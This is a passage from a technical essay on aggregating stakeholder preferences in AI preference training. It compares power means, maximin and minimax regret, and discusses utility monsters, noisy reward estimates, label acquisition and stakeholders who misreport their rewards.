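The shortfall rule solves the problem of low ceilings by giving more influence to people with large ranges. It favors Ana because she has more to lose. Even if Ben gets nothing, his shortfall is only 0.4, and Ana reaches that shortfall after losing 40% of the prompts. In general, if their ranges are a and b, maximin gives Ana b/(a + b) of the prompts and the shortfall rule gives her a/(a + b). Under the shortfall rule, someone with ten times their opponent's range gets 91%, and would still get 91% against a hundred identical opponents because the rule depends only on the largest shortfall.

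Decision theorists call the shortfall regret, and the rule minimax regret. Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang applied it to this kind of training problem in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022), where the possible sources of test data take the place of stakeholders. They showed that minimizing the worst loss doesn't guarantee a small regret for every source, because some sources have a high loss under any model. For example, if a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring their average logarithmic loss below 0.69. If they split 90 to 10, the minimum is 0.33. Even when a model predicts both groups as well as possible, so that both regrets are zero, a worst-loss rule still gives priority to the evenly split group.

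Both of the 2024 methods use regret in their analysis but not in their training objective. Chakraborty and colleagues define an "alignment gap", the difference between what a group gets from the shared policy and what it would get from its own best policy. They prove that with a single reward model this gap has a lower bound that rises as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. However, their algorithm maximizes the lowest reward instead of minimizing the gap. Ramesh and colleagues score their synthetic experiments partly by the largest such gap, but train the model to minimize the worst loss.

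One reason may be that measuring each group's ceiling requires training a separate policy for every group. The equal-fraction rule also requires this. It is one of several ways to put rewards on a common range before aggregating them.

### Blends and milder exponents

Developers who don't know the ceilings can still limit how much they spend on the worst-off. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case objective may be "overly conservative" and propose a blend:

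(1 − χ) × (average loss) + χ × (worst group's loss),

where χ runs from 0 to 1. With two groups and χ = 0.5, the worse-off group gets at most three times the weight of the other. With 100 groups it can get 101 times the weight of any other, so the same χ is much closer to maximin when there are many groups.

In the example where Ben's reward levels off, an even blend applied to rewards gives him 26% of the prompts and a reward of 1.83, about three-quarters of his ceiling, while Ana keeps a reward of 7.36. The blend works less well when rewards don't level off. If Ana's reward is x and Ben's is 0.4(1 − x), any χ below 3/7 gives Ana all the prompts and any χ above it gives Ben 71% of them, so no setting reliably produces a split in between.

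A less extreme p changes the split gradually. In the same example, Ben gets 68% of the prompts at p = −5, 61% at p = −1, 50% at p = 0 and 29% at p = 0.5. The split at p = 0 matches the equal-fraction rule and the split at p = 0.5 matches the shortfall rule, and the developer doesn't have to measure anyone's ceiling separately. The match with the shortfall rule holds only for two people. Against a hundred opponents with the same range, one person gets half the prompts under the shortfall rule but only 0.01% at p = 0.5.

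### When the ceiling is the developer's doing

One reason to accept some of this drawback is that ceilings depend on the developer's earlier choices. A ceiling is the best result among the available policies, and those choices determine which policies are available. Suppose a model learned from very little Yoruba text. A Yoruba speaker gets a reward of 2.9, and further training could raise it only to 3. The shortfall rule records a loss of only 0.1 and treats the speaker as well served. That is badly wrong if collecting more Yoruba text would raise the ceiling to 8. Under maximin, the speaker at least still counts as the person with the lowest reward.

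Training can also raise some apparent ceilings on how well a model satisfies a group. Ramesh and colleagues found that two of their five country groups were behind before preference training began, and traced the difference to the original language model. Giving those groups more weight still improved their results, so part of the deficit was correctable.

But if the speaker really is at 2.9 out of 3, more weight in training can add only 0.1, however much others lose. It would be more useful to collect the missing text or start from a better model. Developers can tell which response is needed by tracking both the reward and the shortfall. When the reward is low, a large shortfall calls for more weight in training, while a small one calls for a change outside training.

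Neither number shows why the ceiling is low. Many people would accept a 14-to-1 trade-off to help a disabled user for whom the model can do little, but not to help someone who simply dislikes the model's style. That judgment depends partly on whether people are responsible for being hard to satisfy, which rewards don't measure.

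## Utility monsters and high-intensity stakeholders

A high p has the opposite bias and favors people who gain a great deal from each change to the model, even when the model already serves them well. Philosophers have debated the extreme case since 1974, when Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* introduced the utility monster.

Nozick imagined beings who gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If the right choice is always the one with the highest total utility, everyone else must give these beings all they have, because each transfer raises the total. Nozick found this unacceptable. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, explains that the passage comes from a chapter on the moral limits of the state and targets the idea that a state may make one person suffer to spare another greater suffering. According to Reason's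 review of the book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick held that people have separate lives, so nobody may sacrifice one person for others.

### Whether such a being is possible

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He thought that we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", and that a case we cannot imagine cannot test a moral principle. But he still saw a problem with adding up well-being. An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes", could have a higher total than a smaller, happier one. Parfit called this population another utility monster, and one we can imagine.

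Ponthiere answers that a monster doesn't need an extraordinarily good life, only to gain more than others from each additional resource. Subtracting a constant from the monster's well-being can make it worse off than everyone else without changing which division of resources maximizes the total. Similarly, with reward models at p = 1, adding a constant to one person's rewards has no effect on training, but multiplying them by 100 gives that person 100 times the weight. A large multiplier is easy to imagine, and a developer can create one by accident.

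Another reply is that real beings have diminishing returns, so the thousandth apple adds less than the first. This makes monsters rarer but doesn't rule them out. Ponthiere's definition, which allows for diminishing returns, counts someone as a monster if maximizing the total would leave each ordinary person with no more than a small fraction of an equal share. Suppose 101 people divide 101 units of a resource, and x units give each of them a well-being of k√x, where k is 1 for everyone except the monster. Maximizing the total leaves each of the others with a tenth of an equal share if the monster's k is about 30, and a hundredth if it is 100. With constant returns, the monster would get everything at any k above 1.

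### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians accept that one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell defends this view with the example of a monster that begins in terrible suffering. Any unowned resource that could spare a human a week of mild suffering could instead spare the monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks the monster should plausibly get all of these resources.

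Chappell offers two explanations for why Nozick's original case seems so much worse. One is that happiness may have an upper limit while suffering does not, so the happy monster we picture would gain too little to justify the sacrifice. The other is that people care more about benefits to the worse-off, a view called prioritarianism. A power mean with p below 1 also gives these benefits more weight, so it can favor the suffering monster over the happy one. The utilitarian rule gives both monsters the same weight if they gain the same amount.

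I think Chappell's example does show that one stakeholder may sometimes outweigh many.

 But the argument takes the size of the suffering as given, whereas a developer has only an estimate of it.

### A monster for every rule

A common extension of Nozick's argument is that every aggregation rule has its own monster. For maximin, the monster is a permanently miserable being who gains only a tiny amount from each resource, like the patients in Arrow's example. Chappell mentions a similar problem for prioritarians, which Theron Pummer calls the "Priority Monster".

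A theorem supports part of this claim. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that anyone who accepts two principles must also accept maximin, and so faces Arrow's objection. The first principle is that tiny gains to well-off people, however many of them there are, never justify a much larger loss to the worst-off. The second is that copying the whole population should not change the ranking of outcomes. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* describes the opposite difficulty for rules that give the worst-off extra but limited weight. Under these rules, trivial benefits to enough people can still outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person.

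For any finite p, small gains to enough people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. At p = −1, suppose the worst-off person's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, while other people's rewards rise from 10 to 10.01. The power mean rises once slightly more than 10,000 people receive that gain.

But some rules allow more plausible monsters than others. Under the Nash rule, a person gains nothing from a larger reward scale alone when rewards start from zero. To justify halving the rewards of 100 other people, a monster's own reward would have to rise by a factor of more than 2^100, or about 10^30. At p = −1, by contrast, the lone person in the earlier example needed only a reward scale a hundredth of everyone else's, which could easily happen in real data.

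### How quickly the required scale grows

For positive p, one person facing N identical opponents gets half of a shared model when that person's reward scale is N^(1/p) times the opponents' scale. The table shows how quickly this multiple grows as p falls.

| p | Scale needed against 100 | Scale needed against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 167 | 28,000 |
| 0.75 | 464 | 215,000 |
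| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.25 | 100 million | 10^16 |

A value of p just below 1 gives little protection. Against 100 opponents, someone with a scale of 150 gets 28% of the model at p = 0.9, and someone with a scale of 300 gets 99.5%. At p = 0.5, a scale of 300 gets less than 4%.

Above p = 1, the power mean gives more weight to higher rewards, so moving reward from a worse-off person to a better-off one raises the mean. The best policy in this example therefore gives every prompt to one side, and the lone person wins with any scale above N^(1/p). Against 100 opponents, that threshold is 10 at p = 2 and 4.6 at p = 3. As p goes to infinity, any scale above 1 is enough, because only the highest reward counts.

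### When consistency counts as intensity

A reward model can turn an ordinary person into a utility monster. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses A over B with probability P has a reward gap of

ln(P / (1 − P)).

If Carla chooses A 99% of the time, her reward gap is ln(99), or about 4.6. If Dev chooses B 60% of the time, his is ln(1.5), or about 0.4. Carla's gap is therefore about 11 times Dev's. If a developer fits a separate reward model to each person, sets the reward for each person's less-preferred answer to zero and averages the results, Carla outweighs eleven people like Dev.

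Carla may care more than Dev does. She may also just be paying closer attention, or know the subject better. To allow for this, we can write the probability that person i chooses A as

σ(βᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))),

where uᵢ is how much the person values each answer and βᵢ is how reliably their choices follow those values. The choices reveal only the product of βᵢ and the gap in value. Carla and Dev could both have a gap of 1, with a β of 4.6 for her and 0.4 for him. Someone torn between two medical treatments might even choose erratically because the decision matters so much. A stakeholder can also be consistent on purpose, to exaggerate a preference.

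The exponent determines who benefits from this confusion. At p = 0.5, Carla gets more than half the model against three people like Dev, but not against four. At p = 0, her consistency gives her no advantage. At p = −1, one person like Dev gets more than half against eleven people like Carla.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give everyone the same β and limit each person's utilities to between 0 and 1. With enough repeated comparisons from one person, a developer could then recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. The shared β makes this possible, but it also makes an erratic rater appear to care little.

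### What happens when developers pool the data

Most developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which limits the influence of consistent people. On a single pair of answers, nobody can move the pooled choice rate by more than their own vote. Carla's 99% choice rate is 49 percentage points from an even split and Dev's 60% is 10 points from it, so she outweighs four people like him instead of eleven.

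This also limits the influence of people whose strong preferences are real. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% mildly prefer one option, with a utility gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. The majority choose their preferred option 73% of the time and the minority almost never choose it, so it wins about 51% of comparisons. The pooled model therefore ranks it first, however much the minority would lose. If the minority's utility gap is 10, average utility is 2.3 lower with the majority's option than with the other.

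Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the data, the pooled model weights each person by the average variance of their choices, so erratic people get more weight per unit of utility than consistent people. For the normally distributed data they assume, a person's weight falls only about as fast as their utility grows, so their total influence levels off. Their conclusion that the most decisive people are ignored in the limit therefore goes too far.

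How much average utility can pooling lose? Gölz and colleagues measure this by a method's distortion, the best attainable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the attainable average. Nash Learning from Human Feedback comes close to this limit. It is designed to find a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. (Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash social welfare.) Standard RLHF has at least about twice that distortion when β is large, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to the starting model.

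The sign estimator is a simpler method that aims to recover the average. It trains the reward model to match as many individual choices as possible, which pushes the model toward the majority's choice on each pair. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice also has the higher average utility. The 70–30 example is not symmetric, so the sign estimator would give the same wrong result there as the pooled model.

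Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each would be to prefer one answer to another. Compared with the standard method, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and disagreements with the true average from about 12–13% of pairs to about 8%. It also did better than sorting people into two, three or five groups and fitting a reward model to each. However, the "true" utilities came from the simulated people's choice probabilities, so the test treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences, and a method that recovered this average perfectly would restore Carla's elevenfold influence.

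### Digital minds as real utility monsters

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, could one day exist. They describe several ways conscious software might become a super-beneficiary. It might run thousands of times faster than a human brain and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. It might also need far fewer resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that energy would support 120 times as much life.

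Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans evolved stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers of digital minds would not have to keep that imbalance.

It is hard to tell whether someone has superhumanly strong preferences, because a person's choices show how strong one preference is relative to their others, but not relative to anyone else's. Rescaling everyone's preferences to have equal influence would avoid most utility monsters, but it could also give a digital thermostat the same say as a complex mind.

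*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being outweighing humans with a large number of beings doing so. Under a power mean with p = 0, one mind with a million times the usual reward scale gets no extra influence, but a million copies of an ordinary mind, each counted as a stakeholder, get 99.99% of the influence over a model they share with 100 humans. Lowering p to zero therefore doesn't stop someone from gaining influence by making copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

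"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. This would be almost ideal by utilitarian standards, and humans could still be very well off if digital minds made the world rich enough. If each side counts as one stakeholder and the digital side gains 10,000 times as much from each unit of resources, maximizing a power mean with p = 0.5 gives this split, while p = 0 gives each side half.

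### Measuring intensity and deciding how much it counts

Whether Carla really cares 11 times as much as Dev is a question of fact. A developer could test their attention by including some comparisons with one plainly wrong answer. If Dev often chooses that answer, his small reward scale probably reflects carelessness. If he doesn't, he may care less about the other comparisons or find them harder.

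Better data cannot settle how much a real difference between stakeholders should count, because that is a moral question. Chappell would let a great enough need outweigh everyone else's, while Nozick would reject sacrificing the others even if the utility figures were correct. Someone can agree with Chappell and still object to giving Carla extra influence for paying attention.

The exponent p cannot separate these questions, because it applies to the recorded number in the same way regardless of what produced it. Suppose a kidney patient relies on a model for advice about which foods are safe, while other users mainly care about its tone. Moving p from 1 to 0 removes Carla's accidental advantage, but it also removes any extra weight the patient gets for having more at stake.

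## Stakeholders whose rewards are poorly estimated

Carla's advantage over Dev comes from how consistently she chooses, so it would remain no matter how many comparisons she made. Other errors in a recorded reward are due to chance and shrink as people supply more labels. These chance errors do the most harm when p is low, because a low p gives extra weight to any group that happens to have a low estimate.

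### The lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose several groups have the same true reward under a policy, and the developer estimates each group's reward with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of the estimates is unbiased, but the lowest estimate tends to be too low because it belongs to the group with the lowest error. On average, it is 1.54σ below the truth with 10 groups, 2.51σ with 100 and 3.24σ with 1,000. Dividing people into more groups therefore makes the worst-off group look worse, even if the model has not changed.

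Groups with large errors come out lowest more often. If nine groups have σ = 0.1 and one has σ = 0.5, the noisy group comes out lowest about 38% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten had equal errors. By symmetry, it comes out highest just as often. With a low p, chance alone will often give this group either the most weight or the least.

At a finite p, noise lowers the power mean by about

(1 − p)σ² / (2μ),

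where μ is the true reward that all the groups share. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bias is 0.005 at p = 0, 0.01 at p = −1 and 0.03 at p = −5. The formula assumes many groups, positive estimates, and errors small enough that (1 − p)σ/μ is well below 1. It fails for extreme exponents. At p = −100 it gives a bias of 0.505, but with 100 groups even the lowest estimate is only about 0.25 too low, and a power mean can never fall below its lowest entry.

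Errors in the weights matter more than a bias that is the same for every policy, because such a bias would not change which policy wins. Suppose two groups each have a true reward of 1, but the developer estimates one at 0.7 and the other at 1.3. The first group gets 1.9 times the weight of the second at p = 0, 3.4 times at p = −1 and 41 times at p = −5. Underestimating a reward adds more weight than overestimating it by the same amount removes, so these errors do not cancel out. Noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 raises a group's average weight by about 1% at p = 0 and 26% at p = −5.

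### Why small groups have the most to lose

The standard error of a group's estimated reward falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a group with 25 labels has ten times the standard error of a group with 2,500. The model serves the small group more than the developer intended if its reward is underestimated, and neglects it if its reward is overestimated. Overestimates are harder to discover because developers tend to investigate groups that look dissatisfied.

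Choosing a policy by its estimated rewards also favors overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate policies serve a small group equally well, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. The estimate for the policy that looks best for the group will be 2.51 standard deviations too high on average. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, concludes that models which seem fair on training data can be systematically biased against small groups for this reason. He also finds that the accuracy of a utilitarian score depends on the average uncertainty across groups, while that of a maximin score depends more on uncertainty about disadvantaged groups, for which developers often have the least data.

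Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured how poor reward estimates affect the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority that wanted short ones and a minority that mainly wanted positive ones. By the minority's standard, the trained model scored 0.67 when the minority supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%. A maximin model trained on the true scores reached 0.81, so the method lost much of its benefit for a group it is supposed to protect.

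### When one group's labels are noisy

Some errors do not shrink with more data. Suppose a group prefers A to B 90% of the time, but mistakes flip 20% of its labels. The recorded rate is then 74%, and as more labels are collected, the fitted reward gap approaches about 1.05 instead of 2.2.

*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem in Group-DRO, a method that trains at each step on the group with the highest loss. Its simplest test had a noisy group of 450 examples with 20% of the labels flipped, a clean group of 450 and a clean minority of 100. The model could not fit the flipped labels, so the noisy group's loss stayed highest and Group-DRO trained only on that group. This resembles the problem of a low ceiling, except that the same model would have suited all three groups.

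Their alternative, Common Gradient Descent, favors groups whose training data would most reduce the average loss across all groups. It lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. The variance of the learned parameters across six runs fell from 1.88 to 0.32, so the result depended less on chance. In a similar test with images of handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.8%.

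Group-DRO is still useful when labels are reliable and ordinary training performs poorly on a group. It raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 85% on bird photographs and from 45% to 86% on celebrity faces. On a different collection of datasets, it did worse than ordinary training in four of five evaluations, although two of those four gaps were well within the variation between runs.

A drawback of Common Gradient Descent is that it cannot distinguish a group with noisy labels from a group whose members want something different from everyone else. It reduces a group's weight if training on that group would raise the average loss, which can happen in either case.

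More recent methods aim to limit the damage from noise while keeping the worst-group objective. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proves that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best result even with arbitrarily corrupted labels, though only for a single artificial neuron. The objective includes an optional penalty for moving away from equal group weights, which keeps one group from dominating training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that also trains against the worst plausible version of each group's data. In the paper's experiments, the method improved worst-group accuracy over methods that handle only differences between groups or only uncertainty within them.

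### Pessimistic estimates

Zhong and colleagues also use the worst plausible case, but apply it to rewards learned from comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward for each party, using a set of features that all the parties share.
2. Around each fitted reward, construct a confidence set, a range of rewards compatible with that party's comparisons.
3. Score each candidate policy by the lowest welfare that any combination of rewards in these sets would give it.
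4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best possible welfare by at most a constant times

C* · √[(1/n)(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ))].

Here M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Each response has d features, which the parties' rewards combine in only r independent ways. C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's answers for the worst-covered party. If parties supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest number, so quadrupling the comparisons from the party with the fewest halves the bound, as long as that party still has the fewest.

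The bound is the same for the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules, but noise may still affect them differently because the bound is only an upper limit on the error and leaves out constants. In a simulation with 24 parties, the pessimistic Nash method came closer to the best policy than either separate or pooled reward models at every sample size from 150 to 3,000.

Pessimism combined with maximin can favor a group just because little is known about it. In the earlier example of ten groups with equal true rewards, if each estimate is replaced with a lower bound two standard errors below it, the noisy group comes out lowest about 90% of the time, up from 38%. Training the model for that group doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the group can keep its priority even after the model serves it well.

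This protects the group from neglect caused by an overestimate. But the margin is smaller for answers similar to those its members have already compared, so pessimism also steers the model toward familiar answers and away from others they might like more.

Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract an uncertainty margin, but they compute it from the whole dataset, so it is the same for every group and cannot change which group ranks lowest. Even a group that had supplied no labels would get the same margin, so the margin must understate the uncertainty about how a small group's preferences differ from those of other groups.

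### Choosing whose labels to buy

A more direct response to uncertainty is to collect better data. Ding and colleagues (October 2026), who divide a limited budget of human labels between people, call their method Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, or WAPA. It maximizes

Σ wᵢ h(Uᵢ + ε), where h(u) = u^p/p, or log u at p = 0.

The weight wᵢ is a fixed priority for person i, and Uᵢ is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The exponent p is the paper's curvature parameter ρ.

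The true errors are unknown until someone buys the labels, so WAPA estimates them. It uses a small language model to predict each person's choices and treats the average prediction of three other models as the truth. WAPA buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the exact maximum of the estimated objective.

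They tested it mainly on synthetic preferences for simulated people from four regions, with human labels for 20% of comparisons. (The "human" labels came from the dataset.) These are the label-quality results for Africa, as percentages, where the priority group is a random tenth of the people:

| Method | Average | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
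| Random purchases | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, p = 1, equal priority | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, p = −5, double priority | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Lowering p to −5 had little effect on its own. With equal priorities, it raised the quality of the worst-served tenth's labels by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across the four regions, probably because people's utilities were already similar and the constant ε = 0.5 made them more so. Before any purchases, even at p = −5, someone with the worst-served group's average utility had only about 25% more weight than someone with the overall average.

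Doubling the priority of the chosen group had a larger effect. At p = 1 it improved that group's labels by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget on a tenth of the people and lowered both the average and the results of the worst-served. Keeping the double priority but moving from p = 1 to p = −5 recovered 0.4 to 0.6 points of the average and 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served, while the priority group did worse. Here the low p helped both the average and the worst-served because it offset a fixed priority that was too strong.

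Ding and colleagues then trained models on the labels. With p = −5 and double priority, the best competing method recovered 50–59% of the average gap between AI labels and true labels, while WAPA recovered 75–86%. For the worst-served tenth, WAPA recovered 72–105%. In absolute terms, WAPA beat that competitor by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-served tenth. In the two regions where they varied the welfare settings, each measure changed by at most 0.13 points, so choosing informative labels mattered much more than choosing p.

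In a small follow-up, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited someone else, based on a description of that person. WAPA's average rank was about the same as that of a model trained on all the true labels (2.30 against 2.31, where 1 is best), although the latter came first more often. Each trained model also received a description of the person it was serving, so the experiments do not test a single policy that has to compromise between people who disagree.

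WAPA is weakest where all the models make the same error. Suppose someone prefers A 90% of the time, but every model predicts 10%. The estimated squared error is 0.09, but the true squared error is 0.73, so WAPA would treat this person as well represented and use its budget on others. An unusual minority is the kind of group whose preferences the models are likely to get wrong in the same way.

### What each remedy costs an unusual minority

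Suppose a small group has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard error of 1.5, while every other group has an accurately measured reward of 5. True rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across groups. The table shows how much weight the small group gets relative to any other group at p = −1. The correct weight is 6.25 if its true reward is 2, and 1 if its true reward is 5.

| Remedy | Small group's relative weight |
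|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Lower bound, one standard error down | 100 |
| Pull toward the shared mean | 1.5 |
| Trim the lowest group | 0 |
| Raise p to 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ten times the labels | Usually 4 to 11 if the true reward is 2, or 0.8 to 1.2 if it is 5 |

Only the extra labels produce a different weight in the two cases. They also take the most work, because halving a standard error takes four times as many labels. A small group may struggle to supply them, since each member must answer ten times as many questions to match the precision of a group ten times larger. Developers also need some extra labels from groups that look satisfied, because otherwise they will never correct the overestimates.

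Pulling estimates toward a shared mean, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the average error across groups. The fraction of a group's distance from the mean that survives is

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true rewards between groups and σ is the group's standard error. For the small group this is 0.31, which moves its estimate from 2 to 4.1. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a reason to do this: a planner who divides spending between public policies using raw estimates can do much worse than one with perfect information, and studying more policies does not remove the gap. But if the small group's true reward is 2, shrinkage takes away about three-quarters of the weight it should have. With ten times the labels, the estimate would move only to 2.6, so the cost falls as evidence accumulates.

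Developers can also share information between groups' reward models without pulling every group toward one average. Mukherjee and colleagues learn a common set of features from all groups and let each group weight them differently. In their film-review test, both groups valued short reviews. In a second test on school math problems, both valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority long, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's scores with separate and shared reward models.

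| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Math, separate | Math, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped at every size when the groups' tastes overlapped. When their tastes conflicted, it helped a minority that supplied 10% of the data or less and hurt one that supplied 15% or more. This is consistent with sharing reducing noise but also blurring real differences. The exact crossover is uncertain because the separate models did better at 1% than at 5%, which suggests that chance affected the results.

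Trimming removes the lowest estimates before aggregation. It also limits the effect of some false reports, which noise already makes harder to predict. But it removes only part of the bias. With 100 equally well-off groups, dropping the lowest five estimates leaves the lowest remaining one about 1.6σ too low on average, compared with 2.5σ before trimming. Trimming can also remove all of a minority's influence on the aggregate when that minority really is the worst-off, because its estimate is likely to be among those dropped.

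Capping the size of each person's contribution, known as clipping, is less drastic but can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) points out that a cap may cancel the extra weight meant for a minority. If a group makes up 1% of the data and the objective gives it half the weight, each member's contribution is multiplied by 50. A cap applied after that multiplication can remove most of the increase. The paper's method instead draws more examples from the group, which also makes the group's updates less erratic.

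Raising p requires no extra data and protects against errors in every group at once, but it also reduces the priority of groups that really are badly off. Even if the estimates are precise, a group with a reward of 2 gets 6.25 times the weight of a group with a reward of 5 when p = −1, but only 1.6 times when p = 0.5. Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule avoids a fixed choice of p, but noise can keep it from switching to plain averaging. If measurement errors are more than about a tenth of the average reward, equally well-off groups will usually look unequal enough for the rule to keep the extra weights.

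## When understating or exaggerating a reward pays

Random errors can push a stakeholder's recorded reward up or down, but a stakeholder who lies can pick the direction that helps them. Stakeholders gain influence by seeming worse off than they are when p is low, and by seeming to care more than they do when p is high.

### What a stakeholder can falsify

Someone who knows how the developer combines rewards could misstate several things:

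- The scale. Ana could multiply all her rewards by the same number.
- The zero point. She could subtract a constant from all her rewards, which makes her look worse off and raises her weight at any p below 1.
- The relative value of the options. She could rate a compromise lower than she really values it.
- The number or size of groups. She could claim to speak for ten people, or open ten accounts.

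Most raters compare answers instead of scoring them, but they can change the scale of their recorded rewards by choosing more or less consistently. If Carla chose her preferred answer 61% of the time instead of 99%, her recorded reward gap would be a tenth as large. Dev could exaggerate his gap 11-fold by choosing as consistently as Carla does. A developer would struggle to detect Carla's lie because it would look just like carelessness.

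A stakeholder can also gain by misreporting the value of a compromise without rescaling all her rewards. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, a compromise worth 2 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben narrowly beats her favorite answer, which is worth 4 to her and nothing to him. If Ana reports that the compromise is worth 1.5 to her, its score falls to 0.93, below her favorite's score of 1, and her favorite wins. Her true reward rises from 2 to 4, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero.

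Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study the utilitarian rule with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that if a group likes some responses more than others but gives every response a positive reward, it can always gain by reporting its least favorite response as worse than it is, whatever the other groups report.

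Sun and colleagues also tested two lies using models based on Llama-2 7B. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size, or by inflating its own rewards and subtracting part of the other group's. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the original text. The lies were simulated, so the tests show that lying can benefit a group but not how often people would do it.

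### The incentive to misstate scale

When Ana and Ben are in total conflict, the odds that the model follows Ana are (a/b)^(p/(1−p)), where a and b are their reward scales. The developer knows only the scales they report. If Ana multiplies hers by c, she multiplies the odds by

c^(p/(1−p)).

Her true reward is still her true scale times her share of the prompts, so she benefits from any lie that raises her share.

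If she instead claims to be k people, her pull on the model is k times as strong, and the odds rise by a factor of k^(1/(1−p)). The table shows how tenfold lies would change Ana's share if she and Ben have the same true scale and he is honest. Without a lie, her share would be 50% in every row.

| p | Reports ten times her scale | Reports a tenth of her scale | Claims to be ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
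| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| −1 | 24% | 76% | 76% |
| −5 | 13% | 87% | 59% |
| Maximin | 9% | 91% | 50% |

A stakeholder gains by exaggerating the scale of her rewards when p is above zero and by understating it when p is below zero. At p = 0 neither helps, but she can still gain by claiming to be several people. That stops working only under maximin, where understatement is most effective, so no value of p removes both the incentive to misreport scale and the incentive to claim extra people.

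Small lies are much more dangerous near p = 1 than at any negative p, because the exponent p/(1−p) stays between −1 and 0 when p is negative but grows without limit as p approaches 1. Even under maximin, Ana raises her share of the prompts only from 50% to 53% by understating her scale by 10%. Exaggerating it by 10% gives her 70% at p = 0.9 and 99.99% at p = 0.99.

Understatement also hides its effects from the developer. Suppose both true scales are 1 and Ana reports 0.1. Under maximin, Ana's true reward is 0.91 and Ben's is 0.09, but the developer records 0.09 for both. At p = −1, the developer records 0.08 for Ana and 0.24 for Ben, although Ana's true reward is 0.76. A developer who trusted these numbers might lower p further to help her.

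### When everyone lies

Ben has the same incentive as Ana. Neither needs to guess what the other will report, because lying in the same direction helps in every case. If there were no limits on reports and p were not zero, each could always gain by lying a little more.

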